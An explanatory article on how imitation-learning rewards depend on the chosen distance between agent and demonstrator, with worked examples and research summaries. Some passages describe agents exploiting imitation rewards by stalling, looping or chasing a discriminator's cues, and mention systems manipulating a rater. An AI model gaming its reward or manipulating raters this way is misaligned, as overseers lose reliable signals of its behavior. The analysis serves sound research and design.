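# Choosing the distance between agent and demonstrator behavior in imitation rewards

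## What does it mean to reward an agent for behaving like a demonstrator?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model) learns a task from recorded examples of a demonstrator doing it. The demonstrator can be a person or a program. Papers often call it the "expert", but it need not be especially good at the task. Imitation learning suits tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to score, such as grasping a cup or driving in traffic.

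An imitation reward measures how closely an agent's behavior matches a set of demonstrations, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as possible. The designer has to choose a distance that defines "closely". Researchers use several families of distance: f-divergences, Wasserstein distances, trajectory alignments and bisimulation metrics. All of them give a perfect score to an exact match, but they score imperfect matches differently. Nearly every agent matches the demonstrations imperfectly, and some agents that score well still crash a car or never do the task.

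### A machine that rinses twice

Suppose a machine washes laboratory glassware. A vessel arrives on a stand, and at each step the machine either rinses it or releases it to the next bench, where somebody fills it. The demonstrator is a technician who works the controls and always rinses each vessel twice before releasing it. The machine's camera shows that a vessel is on the stand, but not how many times it has been rinsed.

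The state is what the agent observes at a given step. Here there is only one state, "vessel on the stand", and the actions are rinsing and releasing. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The technician always rinses, rinses again, then releases, so every run produces the same trajectory.

Most of the theory also discounts, which means that later steps count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 the technician's three actions weigh 1, 0.9 and 0.81, or 2.71 in total. Rinsing takes up 1.9 of that, about 70%, and releasing the other 30%. Those shares are the technician's occupancy measure: the share of time, often discounted, that a policy spends in each state, state-action pair or pair of successive states. In symbols, for a policy $\pi$ and discount factor $\gamma$,

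$$\rho_\pi(s,a) \;\propto\; \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

### The training loop

The usual procedure goes back to Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give a current description of it, which comes to four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
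2. Compare the record with the demonstrations. Usually this means estimating, for each state-action pair, the density ratio: the demonstrator's probability of that pair divided by the agent's.
3. Turn the comparison into a reward for every step the agent took.
4. Adjust the policy so that it collects more of that reward, then go back to the first step.

Suppose the washing machine starts by choosing with a coin flip. Its occupancy measure is 50% rinsing and 50% releasing, so the density ratios are 1.40 for rinsing and 0.60 for releasing. If the reward is the logarithm of the ratio (one common choice), a rinse earns 0.34 and a release earns −0.51, so the policy shifts toward rinsing. When it reaches 70% rinsing, both ratios equal 1 and both rewards are zero, so the policy has nothing more to learn from them.

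The reward has to be updated through repeated comparisons of the agent with the demonstrator. If the engineers had stopped updating it after the first round, the best policy would have been to rinse forever, collecting 0.34 each time and never incurring the penalty for a release.

### Behavior cloning, which has no loop

Behavior cloning, the simpler alternative, fits a policy that predicts what the demonstrator did next in each state. It uses no reward, and the agent never acts during training. Two out of three actions in the technician's records are rinses, so a policy that sees only the current state can do no better than to rinse with probability 2/3. As a result, it sends a third of the vessels on unrinsed.

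The same problem occurs in real demonstrations. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) studied people steering a robot arm to open a drawer. The people paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. A cloned policy without memory replaced this fixed pause with a separate chance of moving at each step, and drifted into situations the demonstrations did not cover.

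Drift of this kind is the standard complaint against cloning. A small mistake takes the agent somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where it makes a larger one. How fast the errors compound is a matter of some dispute:

- The older analysis had the shortfall against the demonstrator growing with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning with a logarithmic loss can do better. For a deterministic demonstrator and a single policy shared across all steps, the growth is only linear, and it disappears if the total reward at stake stays fixed as the task gets longer.
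- Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, replied that such results need discrete actions, like words or chess moves. For continuous ones, like motor commands, they constructed tasks where any smooth, deterministic imitator suffers errors that grow exponentially with length, even though the physical system damps disturbances by itself.

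The negative result of Simchowitz and colleagues covers every method that learns from recordings alone, including methods that infer a reward. So the training loop's advantage seems to come mostly from practice, which lets the agent see where its own actions lead. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) is consistent with this. It points out that cloning matches the demonstrator's actions in given states, whereas the loop also matches the states the demonstrator visits. In the paper's simulated control tasks, matching states accounted for most of the loop's advantage.

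Despite these problems, nearly every large robot policy today is trained by cloning, usually to predict a chunk of several actions at once. On a suite of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured a 69% success rate for one-step cloning and 89% for chunks. Predicting each single action from an observation several steps old raised the rate to 94%, partly because older observations come from before the agent has drifted far.

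### What to compare

Before choosing a distance, one has to choose which aspect of behavior to compare. The narrowest option, used in behavioral cloning, is to compare the agent's and demonstrator's actions given the same state. This comparison leaves out which states the agent ends up in.

Comparing only states ignores actions, which helps when the recordings are videos or the demonstrator has a different body. It also ignores the direction of movement. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, give the example of a demonstrator who moves clockwise around a circle and an agent that moves counterclockwise. Both visit the same states equally often. The washing machine is an extreme case because it has only one state. Every policy spends all its time there, so a machine that rinses forever gets a perfect score.

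Pairs of successive states restore the direction of travel and still need no record of actions. What they leave out is the cause of each change. Give the machine a third action, scrubbing with acid, that also leaves the vessel on the stand, and acid and water look identical. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, worked out exactly how much goes missing. They used the KL divergence, which is one of the f-divergences (measures of difference between two distributions computed from their density ratio). With $\pi$ for the agent and $D$ for the demonstrator, both acting in the same environment,

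$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_D(s,a)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,s')\,\|\,\rho_D(s,s')\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(a|s,s')\,\|\,\rho_D(a|s,s')\big).$$

The last term measures how much the agent and demonstrator differ in the actions they use to produce a given change from $s$ to $s'$. It is zero when only one action can produce each change. It is generally nonzero for a robot hand, where many combinations of joint forces produce the same movement.

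State-action pairs, on the left of that equation, are the usual choice when the recordings include actions. They show what the agent does in each state and how often, but not in what order. Whole trajectories keep everything in the recording, but there are too many possible trajectories to estimate the probability of each one well from any set of demonstrations. With ten states and a hundred steps, there are $10^{100}$ possible sequences of states.

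### What averaging over time loses

So in practice people compare averages and hope that the trajectories follow. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, proved which way the error goes. For any f-divergence $D_f$, with $\tau$ standing for a trajectory,

$$D_f\big(\rho_D(\tau),\, \rho_\pi(\tau)\big) \;\ge\; D_f\big(\rho_D(s,a),\, \rho_\pi(s,a)\big).$$

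The distance between trajectory distributions is at least as large as the distance between average state-action distributions. A large distance between the averages therefore proves that the trajectory distributions differ, but they can also differ when the averages are close. Averaging pools every trajectory that passes through a given state-action pair, whatever came before or after. Pooling can't create a difference, but it can hide one, because an excess of one trajectory can cancel a shortage of another.

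The washing machine shows how bad this can get. It is adapted from an example in Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, where a policy repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. The trained machine, which rinses with probability 70% at every step, has exactly the technician's occupancy measure, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero. But the machine releases 30% of vessels without any rinse and another 21% after one. Only about 15% of its runs match the technician's, so the KL divergence between trajectories, averaged over the technician's behavior, is $\ln(1/0.147)$, or about 1.9.

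Adding the rinse count to the state would solve the problem, because a theorem that Ho and Ermon rely on would then apply to the demonstrator. Under that theorem, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy among those that depend only on the current state. The theorem doesn't cover a demonstrator who remembers things the state omits. Laroche and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, there is always a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure as such a demonstrator but, in general, different trajectories.

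Comparing whole trajectories would reveal the difference but wouldn't necessarily fix it. Ke and colleagues also showed that behavior cloning already minimizes a trajectory distance, the KL divergence averaged over the demonstrator's behavior. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the density ratio, leaving only the action probabilities. Yet the cloned machine, as we saw, skips the rinse a third of the time. It reproduces "rinse, rinse, release" only 4 times in 27, and no memoryless policy can do better, because such a policy can't track how many rinses it has done.

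### Near-matches and exploitation

A near-match is behavior that differs from the demonstrator's but that a given measure scores as close to it. The 70% machine is a near-match for state-action occupancy but a poor match for trajectories.

Many near-matches are harmless, but an unsafe one causes harm that the demonstrator would have avoided, as when the machine passes on a contaminated vessel. A degenerate near-match scores well without doing the task, for example by stalling or looping, as the machine does when it rinses forever. Burnwal and colleagues describe two more degenerate cases. An agent meant to put a pen in a box can earn reward for the late stages of the task by moving to the box without the pen. And if the measure requires only that each of the agent's states be near some demonstrated state, the agent can score well by staying near one of them.

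Exploitation is training that raises the imitation reward while the intended behavior stays the same or gets worse. An agent might reach a near-match by accident early in training, but this becomes exploitation only when further training reinforces the near-match because it earns a higher reward.

### Three sources of failure

When a well-scoring agent misbehaves, the reason may be that the measure itself scores the wrong behavior higher, and would do so even with unlimited data and perfect arithmetic. Ke and colleagues found cases of this in toy problems small enough to calculate exactly. Under two common f-divergences, a policy that sometimes takes an action the demonstrator never takes ranked above one that sticks to a single demonstrated action.

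Even when the distance measure is suitable, the estimate of it can be bad. Demonstrations are few, so most state-action pairs never appear in them. Ho and Ermon observed that, under exact matching, the agent could then never use a missing pair, even a sensible one. Estimates can also be too low. In the same toy problems, the policies with the lowest estimated distance often had a much larger true distance. This is roughly what one should expect, since training searches for low scores and will find policies whose scores are low by mistake.

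Finally, the conversion into a per-step reward may add an incentive of its own. The standard derivation assumes that runs never end, but real runs do. If the reward is never negative, each extra step can add to the total, so the washing machine can gain by continuing to rinse and delaying the release. Chirra and colleagues note that researchers have worked much more on estimating the density ratio than on this conversion. In their robot simulations, they followed the common practice of fixing every run at 1,000 steps, which removes any gain from stalling or stopping early. In their small arcade games, they let runs end naturally because a fixed length made performance significantly worse.

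A bad estimate of the distance, an added incentive, and a flawed distance measure can all produce a training curve where the reward climbs but the behavior doesn't improve. Each needs a different remedy. More demonstrations help with a bad estimate but do little about the other two. Making every run the same length removes one added incentive. The measure itself is at fault and needs replacing if the bad behavior still scores best when the distance is calculated exactly, on a problem small enough to enumerate.

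## Which behavior counts as closest when the agent cannot copy the demonstrator?

Copying the demonstrator exactly is the best policy under every proper distance, but it is often impossible. According to *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020), one common reason is that designers restrict the policy to a Gaussian distribution over actions. The agent then settles on the achievable behavior with the lowest distance to the demonstrator's, and different distances can favor very different behaviors.

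### Why an exact copy is often out of reach

As Burnwal and colleagues note, an agent that moves differently from its demonstrator may be unable to produce the same changes of state, so someone must work out which changes are feasible before matching anything. If a person demonstrates by remotely controlling the robot's own arm, the arm can make every recorded motion. But the learned policy may still lack the person's dexterity, or training may stall before reaching it.

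A subtler obstacle is that the demonstrator is often a program with information the agent will lack. According to *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025), an agent that copies the demonstrator's actions can learn only their average, which can be strictly worse than the best policy available to the agent.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, measured how much worse an agent does when it lacks information the demonstrator has. In one of their tasks, the agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and has 60 moves to reach a target corner. Only the demonstrator can see which corner is the target, and it walks straight there. After behavior cloning, the agent succeeded 24% of the time, about as often as if it had picked one corner at random. It could succeed every time by walking around all four corners, which takes at most 28 moves, but the demonstrator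 never needs to search, so the agent has no examples of searching to copy. When the researchers gave the agent the demonstrator's information, cloning matched or approached the demonstrator's success rate.

### The block-stacking robot

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar problem with a "copycat" AI, which predicts what its user would do and then does it. A perfect copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do, which is a very simple way to rule out most catastrophes, but problems arise when the copy is imperfect.

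Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't work at that pace. It can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds or knock them over much as the person does. The person wants a slow, successful stack but never demonstrates one.

Christiano argued that, for many natural definitions of the "best" copy, the robot should fail every time. Failing maximizes the chance that robot and person do the same thing, minimizes the KL divergence and makes the two hardest to tell apart. This is easy to check, because there are only three outcomes. Let the robot stack slowly with probability $a$ and knock the pile over otherwise:

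| | Fast success | Slow success | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, $p$ | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Robot, $q$ | 0 | $a$ | $1-a$ |

For a finite list of outcomes $x$, the usual measures are:

- Forward KL, averaged over the demonstrator's behavior: $\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$.
- Reverse KL, averaged over the agent's behavior: $\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their midpoint $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$: $\tfrac12\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}$.
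- Total variation, half the summed differences in probability: $\tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$.
- Chi-squared, of the agent relative to the demonstrator: $\sum_x \frac{(q(x)-p(x))^2}{p(x)}$.
- Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of moving the agent's probability onto the demonstrator's: $\min_T \sum_{x,y} T(x,y)\,c(x,y)$. Here $T(x,y)$ is the amount moved from $x$ to $y$, and $c(x,y)$ is the ground cost, the chosen distance between two single outcomes.

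All but the last are f-divergences. The Wasserstein distance needs a ground cost, set here to 1 between a success and a collapse and to $d$ between a slow success and a fast one. For $a$ up to 0.95, the optimal plan moves the slow successes to fast ones, which contributes $ad$, leaves 5% of runs as collapses, and moves the surplus collapses to fast successes, which contributes $0.95-a$. The total is $ad+(0.95-a)$.

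| Measure | Always collapses ($a=0$) | Stacks slowly 95% of the time | Always stacks slowly ($a=1$) | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | no ranking |
| Reverse KL | 3.0 | ∞ | ∞ | $a=0$ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.593 | 0.658 | 0.693 | $a=0$ |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | any $a$ from 0 to 0.95 |
| Chi-squared | 19 | ∞ | ∞ | $a=0$ |
| Wasserstein, $d=0.2$ | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.24 | $a=0.95$ |
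| Wasserstein, $d=1.2$ | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.19 | $a=0$ |

(The KL and Jensen–Shannon figures are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

Christiano was mostly right. Under reverse KL, even one slow stack in a million runs makes the distance infinite, because the person never stacks slowly, while always failing gives a distance of only $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats. Reverse KL therefore rules out the only useful thing the robot can do. People often recommend it for imitation on grounds of safety, since it keeps the agent from doing anything the demonstrator didn't do. That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a robot that always fails satisfies it while having the person's occasional accident 20 times as often.

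Removing the infinities with a little smoothing does not solve the problem. If the person stacked slowly once in a thousand trials, reverse KL would be finite for every $a$, but it would be lowest when the robot's ratio of slow stacks to collapses matched the person's, 1 to 50. The robot would still fail 98% of the time. Forward KL is infinite for every $a$ because the robot never stacks fast. If the robot could stack fast once in a thousand runs, forward KL would be finite, but it would be lowest when all the other runs collapsed.

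Christiano's claim about telling the two apart depends on how one scores the guess. A judge who sees one run, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, can identify the source 97.5% of the time for any $a$ from 0 to 0.95. An always-failing robot and a mostly successful one are therefore equally good copies under total variation, which measures this accuracy. Scoring the judge's stated confidence on a logarithmic scale corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, under which every extra collapse makes the robot a slightly better copy. The robot that never fails, presumably the one the person would buy, has the worst possible score under both measures because it shares no outcome with the person.

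### Where the judgment about what matters comes in

The f-divergences compare probabilities one outcome at a time, so they ignore how similar a slow success is to a fast one. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this similarity through $d$, the distance between the two outcomes. When $d$ is below 1, slow stacking is closer to the demonstrator's behavior than collapsing is. When $d$ is above 1, the robot gets closest by always failing. When $d$ is 1, every mistake counts equally and the Wasserstein distance equals total variation, so slow stacking and collapsing tie.

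The ground cost therefore determines which differences between behaviors matter, and a careless choice brings back the original problem. Suppose an engineer uses the difference in duration, and a collapse takes 4 seconds. A collapse is then 1 second away from the person's fast stack, while a slow success is 7 seconds away, so the robot minimizes the distance by knocking the blocks over every time. A sensible ground cost is easy to write down for blocks, but it is much less obvious which written answers to questions should count as near each other.

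Designers who use an f-divergence can make the same judgment earlier, when they decide what to record. If the recordings leave out time, fast and slow successes become the same outcome, and a robot with $a=0.95$ matches the person perfectly under every measure in the table. Leaving out time is equivalent to setting $d=0$, and it also gives a perfect score to a robot that takes an hour per stack.

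Even with a good ground cost, the closest robot copies the person's 5% collapse rate, and a robot that always succeeds scores slightly worse (0.24 against 0.19). A distance can show that success and collapse differ, but not that success is better, so that information has to come from another source.

### Stars, ratings and inferred goals

A learned measure can go wrong in a related way. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano considers a video game in which the human demonstrator sometimes collects a star, which the agent can't learn to do. The reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the agent's behavior from the demonstrator's. The discriminator may learn that any player who collects a star is human. The agent then spends its training trying to collect stars, and may finish with very few points even if it could have matched the demonstrator's score in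 other ways.

The example targets a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which assumes that the agent can maximize any weighted sum of the game's features as well as the person can. Under that assumption, the star is harmless because the agent learns to collect it.

Christiano's most obvious remedy is to maximize an objective instead of matching the demonstrator. A rater could score each attempt, or the agent could infer the person's goal from the demonstrations and pursue it. If a standing stack earns 1 and a collapse earns 0, the robot's average score is $a$, which is highest at $a=1$, a result that none of the distances in the table gave.

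An agent that maximizes looks for whatever scores well, including behavior that scores well only because the rater or the inferred goal is wrong. Christiano thought maximization was a sensible fallback but worried about systems that could manipulate a rater while still being unable to imitate one. *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* distinguishes a "liberal" learner, which works out what the demonstrator wants and may pursue it by quite different means, from a "conservative" learner, which tries to do at least as well as the demonstrator under every preference in some large class. In practice, the conservative learner has to copy closely. The liberal robot stacks slowly every time. The conservative robot cannot meet its own standard if the class includes a preference for speed, because nothing it can do is as good as a 3-second stack.

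### Meeting halfway

The remaining option for the conservative learner is to change the demonstrations. In Christiano's proposal, "meeting halfway", the demonstrator adapts to what the agent can do. In the video game, the person stops collecting stars, the discriminator trains again, and the two steps repeat until the agent can copy the person. With the blocks, the person slows down to 10 seconds. If the person can also avoid collapses at that speed, the robot can match the demonstrations exactly by always stacking slowly, and every measure in the table falls to zero.

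*Mimicry and meeting halfway* sets this up as a game among a person, an agent and an evaluator. The person and the agent both attempt the task, and the evaluator guesses which attempt was whose. The agent tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to pass for the agent but must always complete the task.

To see why this should work, suppose the agent keeps failing. The person always succeeds, so an evaluator that can recognize success can tell them apart. They can get stuck here only if the agent can't find a way to do the task that looks human and the person can't find one that looks like the agent's. If a method is available to both and both can learn it, they should eventually find it.

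That condition is hard to meet because the person and the agent may have no behavior in common. For example, a person who can only walk and a robot that can only crawl cannot move in the same way. What they do share may be much less than either can do alone, and Christiano suggests giving the person AI assistants to widen the overlap. The person also has to understand how the discriminator tells them apart from the agent. If the discriminator is a weighted sum of features, they can read the weights. If it is a neural network, they would need trial and error or an explanation of its outputs.

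### Demonstrators that adapt

A demonstrator that is itself a program can adapt automatically during training. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, trained a demonstrator on its task reward minus a penalty for acting differently from the agent:

$$r(s,a) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_D(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big).$$

In a simulated maze, the agent couldn't distinguish the safe path from lava. An ordinary demonstrator cut through the maze, and agents that copied it failed. The penalized demonstrator walked around the outside, and its agent reached the goal in every test run. In a simulated drone task, the demonstrator learned to point the camera where it was flying so that the agent could see the obstacles. The agent's success rate was 46%, compared with 5% for behavior cloning, but the same system without the adaptation reached 38%, so most of the gain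 came from other parts of the system. Adaptation mattered more in a drawer-opening task, where it raised success from 61% to 88%.

A penalty works less well when the agent needs a completely different strategy. On the four-corners task, Mammadov and colleagues found that this method raised the agent's success only to 37%. Their own method, RAIL, restricts the information the demonstrator can use. It passes the agent's and the demonstrator's inputs through encoders trained to keep only the information the two share, and the demonstrator has to act on its encoded input. A separate network predicted the target corner from that encoded input with 25.4% accuracy, which is about chance. Without that information, the demonstrator had to search too, and the agent's success rose to 100%. On two other simulated navigation tasks, success rose from 12% with cloning to 100% with RAIL on one, and from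 28% to 98% on the other.

RAIL is probably the clearest experimental support for adapting the demonstrator, though it reverses Christiano's arrangement. Christiano's game requires completing the task and maximizes resemblance, while RAIL fixes what the demonstrator may use and then maximizes success at the task.

### Two policies matched to each other

A recent system for legged robots, described in *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the game in form. It starts from recordings of human motion that a robot couldn't reproduce. Converting a person's movements to a robot's joints can make the feet slide along the floor or sink into it. A discriminator can then recognize the recordings by these artifacts alone, so its reward gives the agent little guidance on how to move.

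PDM (Parallel-Policy Distribution Matching) trains two policies side by side in simulation. A tracking policy earns reward for following the recorded motion frame by frame. A task policy earns reward for a job such as climbing onto a box. The discriminator compares the two policies with each other and never sees the recordings. With $\rho$ for each policy's occupancy measure over states, the full objective is to maximize both policies' rewards minus

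$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\text{track}}\,\|\,\rho_{\text{task}})+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\text{task}}\,\|\,\rho_{\text{track}})\big].$$

One discriminator is enough for both, because the log density ratio that rewards one policy is the other's with the sign reversed.

The tracking policy acts as a demonstrator with a robot's body, so the simulated robot can perform its motions. On hardware, a 1.5-meter humanoid climbed a 0.56-meter platform after training on recordings of climbing a 0.40-meter one, and it got back up after hard pushes. In simulation, adversarial motion priors (AMP), a standard method that matches fixed recordings, failed at these tasks under the same sparse task rewards. When the AMP-trained robot tried to stand up, it ended up bent over and propped on its head.

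Each policy has its own weight on the matching term. In the hardware runs and the comparisons with AMP, the weight for the demonstrator, the tracking policy, was zero, so only the task policy adapted to match the other. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the agent something feasible to copy. In simulation, PDM followed the recorded motion more accurately than AMP on 7 of 12 clips. AMP trained on a fixed recording of a tracking policy was more accurate than ordinary AMP on 6 of the 12, and was the most accurate of the three methods on the cartwheels and kicks.

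Random noise in the tracking policy's actions also helped. It widens the policy's support, the set of behaviors with nonzero probability, so the two policies overlap more. In a test with an already trained tracking policy, the task policy's error was lowest with a moderate amount of noise. With about three times as much noise, the tracking policy failed every time.

Zhang and colleagues tried mutual matching on one running clip by replacing a growing share of the tracking policy's reward with the matching reward. The matching reward stayed near $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the value for a discriminator that can't tell the policies apart, so adapting the tracking policy could not improve the match, and tracking became less accurate. When matching was the tracking policy's only reward, both policies failed at the task and still earned about 0.69. Christiano's game excludes this outcome by requiring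 the demonstrator to always finish the task. In PDM the task is one term in a sum, and a heavy enough weight on matching can outweigh it.

The running clip was also an easy case for one-way copying, because both policies controlled the same simulated robot and the task policy could already reproduce what the tracking policy did. A better test of mutual matching would pair policies with different abilities, as in the four-corners task, where one-way copying fails.

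## How do the f-divergences differ in what they penalize?

Every f-divergence starts from the density ratio, written here as $u=p/q$, with $p$ for the demonstrator and $q$ for the agent. The members of the family differ only in the function $f$ they apply to this ratio:

$$D_f(p,q)=\sum_x q(x)\,f\big(u(x)\big).$$

The function $f$ must be convex (its curve never bends downward) and satisfy $f(1)=0$. These conditions make the divergence zero for an exact match and never negative. Setting $f(u)=u\ln u$ gives forward KL, and setting $f(u)=-\ln u$ gives reverse KL.

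### Estimating a divergence from samples

For a real robot nobody knows $p$ or $q$. There are only samples: the demonstrations and a record of what the agent did. The way around this is that a convex curve is the upper edge of all its tangent lines:

$$f(u)=\max_t\,\big[\,t\,u-f^*(t)\,\big].$$

Here $t$ is the slope of a line, and $-f^*(t)$ is the height at which the line of that slope crosses the vertical axis. (Mathematicians call $f^*$ the convex conjugate of $f$.) Picking some slope $\varphi(x)$ for every outcome and substituting it into the sum gives the variational form:

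$$D_f(p,q)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\varphi(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[f^*(\varphi(x))\big].$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the unknown ratio, only an average over the demonstrations and an average over the agent's record. We can train a neural network $\varphi$ to increase the right-hand side, which equals the true divergence when $\varphi(x)=f'(u(x))$, the slope of $f$ at the density ratio. If the network is too simple to represent that function, the estimate is too low. Ke and colleagues built a general imitation algorithm, f-VIM, on this bound.

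An ordinary classifier can supply the same information. Suppose a discriminator is trained on 100 actions by the laboratory technician, 70 of them rinses, and 100 by the washing machine that flips a coin, 50 of them rinses. Its best estimate of the probability that a rinse came from the technician is 70/120. The odds are therefore 7 to 5, or 1.4, which is the density ratio for rinsing. In general, the log-odds of a perfect classifier equal $\ln u$. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* adds that this requires equal numbers of examples from each side, since otherwise the log-odds shift by a constant.

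### From the divergence to a reward

The agent's behavior enters the variational form only through the second average, which has a minus sign. To lower the divergence, the agent should therefore raise $f^*(\varphi(x))$, and that quantity becomes its reward. With the best possible $\varphi$, it works out to

$$r(u)=f^*\big(f'(u)\big)=u\,f'(u)-f(u).$$

For forward KL, $f'(u)=\ln u+1$, so the reward is $u(\ln u+1)-u\ln u=u$. For reverse KL, $f'(u)=-1/u$, so the reward is $\ln u-1$. The table gives four common cases, leaving out additive constants and positive multipliers. (The constants do matter when runs can differ in length, because they can make stalling or quitting pay.)

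| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Reward | $u=0.01$ | $u=1$ | $u=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $u\ln u$ | $u$ | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Reverse KL | $-\ln u$ | $\ln u$ | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\big[u\ln u-(1+u)\ln\tfrac{1+u}{2}\big]$ | $\ln(1+u)$ | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(u-1)$ | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Forward KL pays enormous rewards for behavior the agent has neglected, but it hardly separates an action the demonstrator rarely takes ($u=0.01$) from one the demonstrator never takes ($u=0$). Under reverse KL, every tenfold drop in the ratio costs another 2.3, without limit. Jensen–Shannon resembles reverse KL for large ratios and forward KL for small ones. Of these four, only reverse KL makes the penalty for leaving the demonstrator's support unbounded. (The chi-squared divergence from the last section's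 table has an even steeper penalty, proportional to $-1/u$.)

All four rewards rise with $u$ or stay flat, because the slope of the reward is $u f''(u)$, which can't be negative if $f$ is convex. Conversely, for any smooth reward that rises with $u$, integrating $r'(u)/u$ twice gives a convex $f$. One can therefore test whether a proposed smooth reward belongs to some f-divergence by checking that it never falls as $u$ increases.

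One published reward for forward KL, $u$, fails this test. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed that its average is exactly 1 whatever the agent does, because the sum of $q\cdot p/q$ is the demonstrator's total probability. They concluded that this reward gives no training signal and proposed $-u\ln u$ instead, in a method they named FAIRL. The average of the new reward is minus the forward KL, as the test requires.

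But a policy update holds the reward fixed while the policy moves. In the washing machine example, at 50% rinsing, the reward $u$ is 1.4 for a rinse and 0.6 for a release. Moving to 60% rinsing raises the average reward from 1 to 1.08 until the next re-estimate brings it back to 1, so the reward does push the machine toward the technician's behavior. FAIRL's reward is −0.47 for a rinse and 0.31 for a release, so its first update moves the machine toward releasing, away from the technician, and later updates push the same way. Ghasemipour and colleagues observed that their reward severely punishes behavior the demonstrator shows more often than the agent, and interpreted this as covering the demonstrator's distribution from the outside in.

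Even a correct reward is valid only near the policy that produced the samples, so the washing machine would rinse forever if the engineers froze its first reward. For reverse KL, *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning* fixes this by adding a penalty equal to the KL divergence of the new policy's actions from the old policy's. It proves that, with a perfect discriminator, any policy that improves on this combined objective also lowers the reverse KL, however large the update. For the coin-flipping machine, the best policy under the frozen reward and this penalty rinses with probability 70%, which matches the technician's occupancy in a single update.

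### Left of the tree, right of the tree

The best-known difference between the divergences appears when demonstrators do a task in more than one way. Ke and colleagues describe drivers who pass a tree, half on the left and half on the right. The agent's policy is a Gaussian of fixed width over steering angles, so it has one peak and can't copy both habits.

Forward KL becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to anything the demonstrators do. It is lowest when the agent's distribution peaks at the demonstrators' average steering angle, which is straight ahead into the tree. Reverse KL heavily penalizes steering where no demonstrator steered but has no explicit penalty for dropping one of the two routes, so the agent settles on one side. Researchers call the first pattern mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Jensen–Shannon can produce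 either pattern.

Ke and colleagues checked this in the toy problems mentioned earlier, the simpler of which has one state and three actions. The demonstrator picks *a* or *b* with equal probability and never picks *c*. The agent can choose among only three policies: always *a*, always *b*, or a mixture that, at their default setting, picks *a* and *b* 28% of the time each and *c* the other 44%. The distances are easy to calculate:

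| Divergence | Always *a* (or always *b*) | Mixture with 44% *c* | Lowest for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ∞ | 0.58 | Mixture |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | ∞ | One action |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.216 | 0.184 | Mixture |
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.44 | Mixture |

If choosing *c* means hitting the tree, three of the four divergences rank a policy that crashes 44% of the time above one that never crashes. When Ke and colleagues varied the mixture, forward KL strongly favored the mixture and Jensen–Shannon fell in between. Jensen–Shannon ranks the mixture above always choosing *a* whenever the mixture picks *c* less than half the time.

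Their other small problem was a 3-by-3 grid with an undesirable center square, a demonstrator who takes more than one route, and random noise in the movements. They enumerated every policy and calculated each one's occupancy measure exactly. Reverse KL was lowest for a policy that goes right, along one of the demonstrated routes. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon were lowest for a policy that goes up, between the routes, which they count as unsafe. When agents were trained by trial and error with estimated rewards, again only those using reverse KL settled on one demonstrated option in both problems.

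These results depend on restricting the agent's policy. A policy that could put half its probability on each side of the tree and none in the middle would match the demonstrators exactly.

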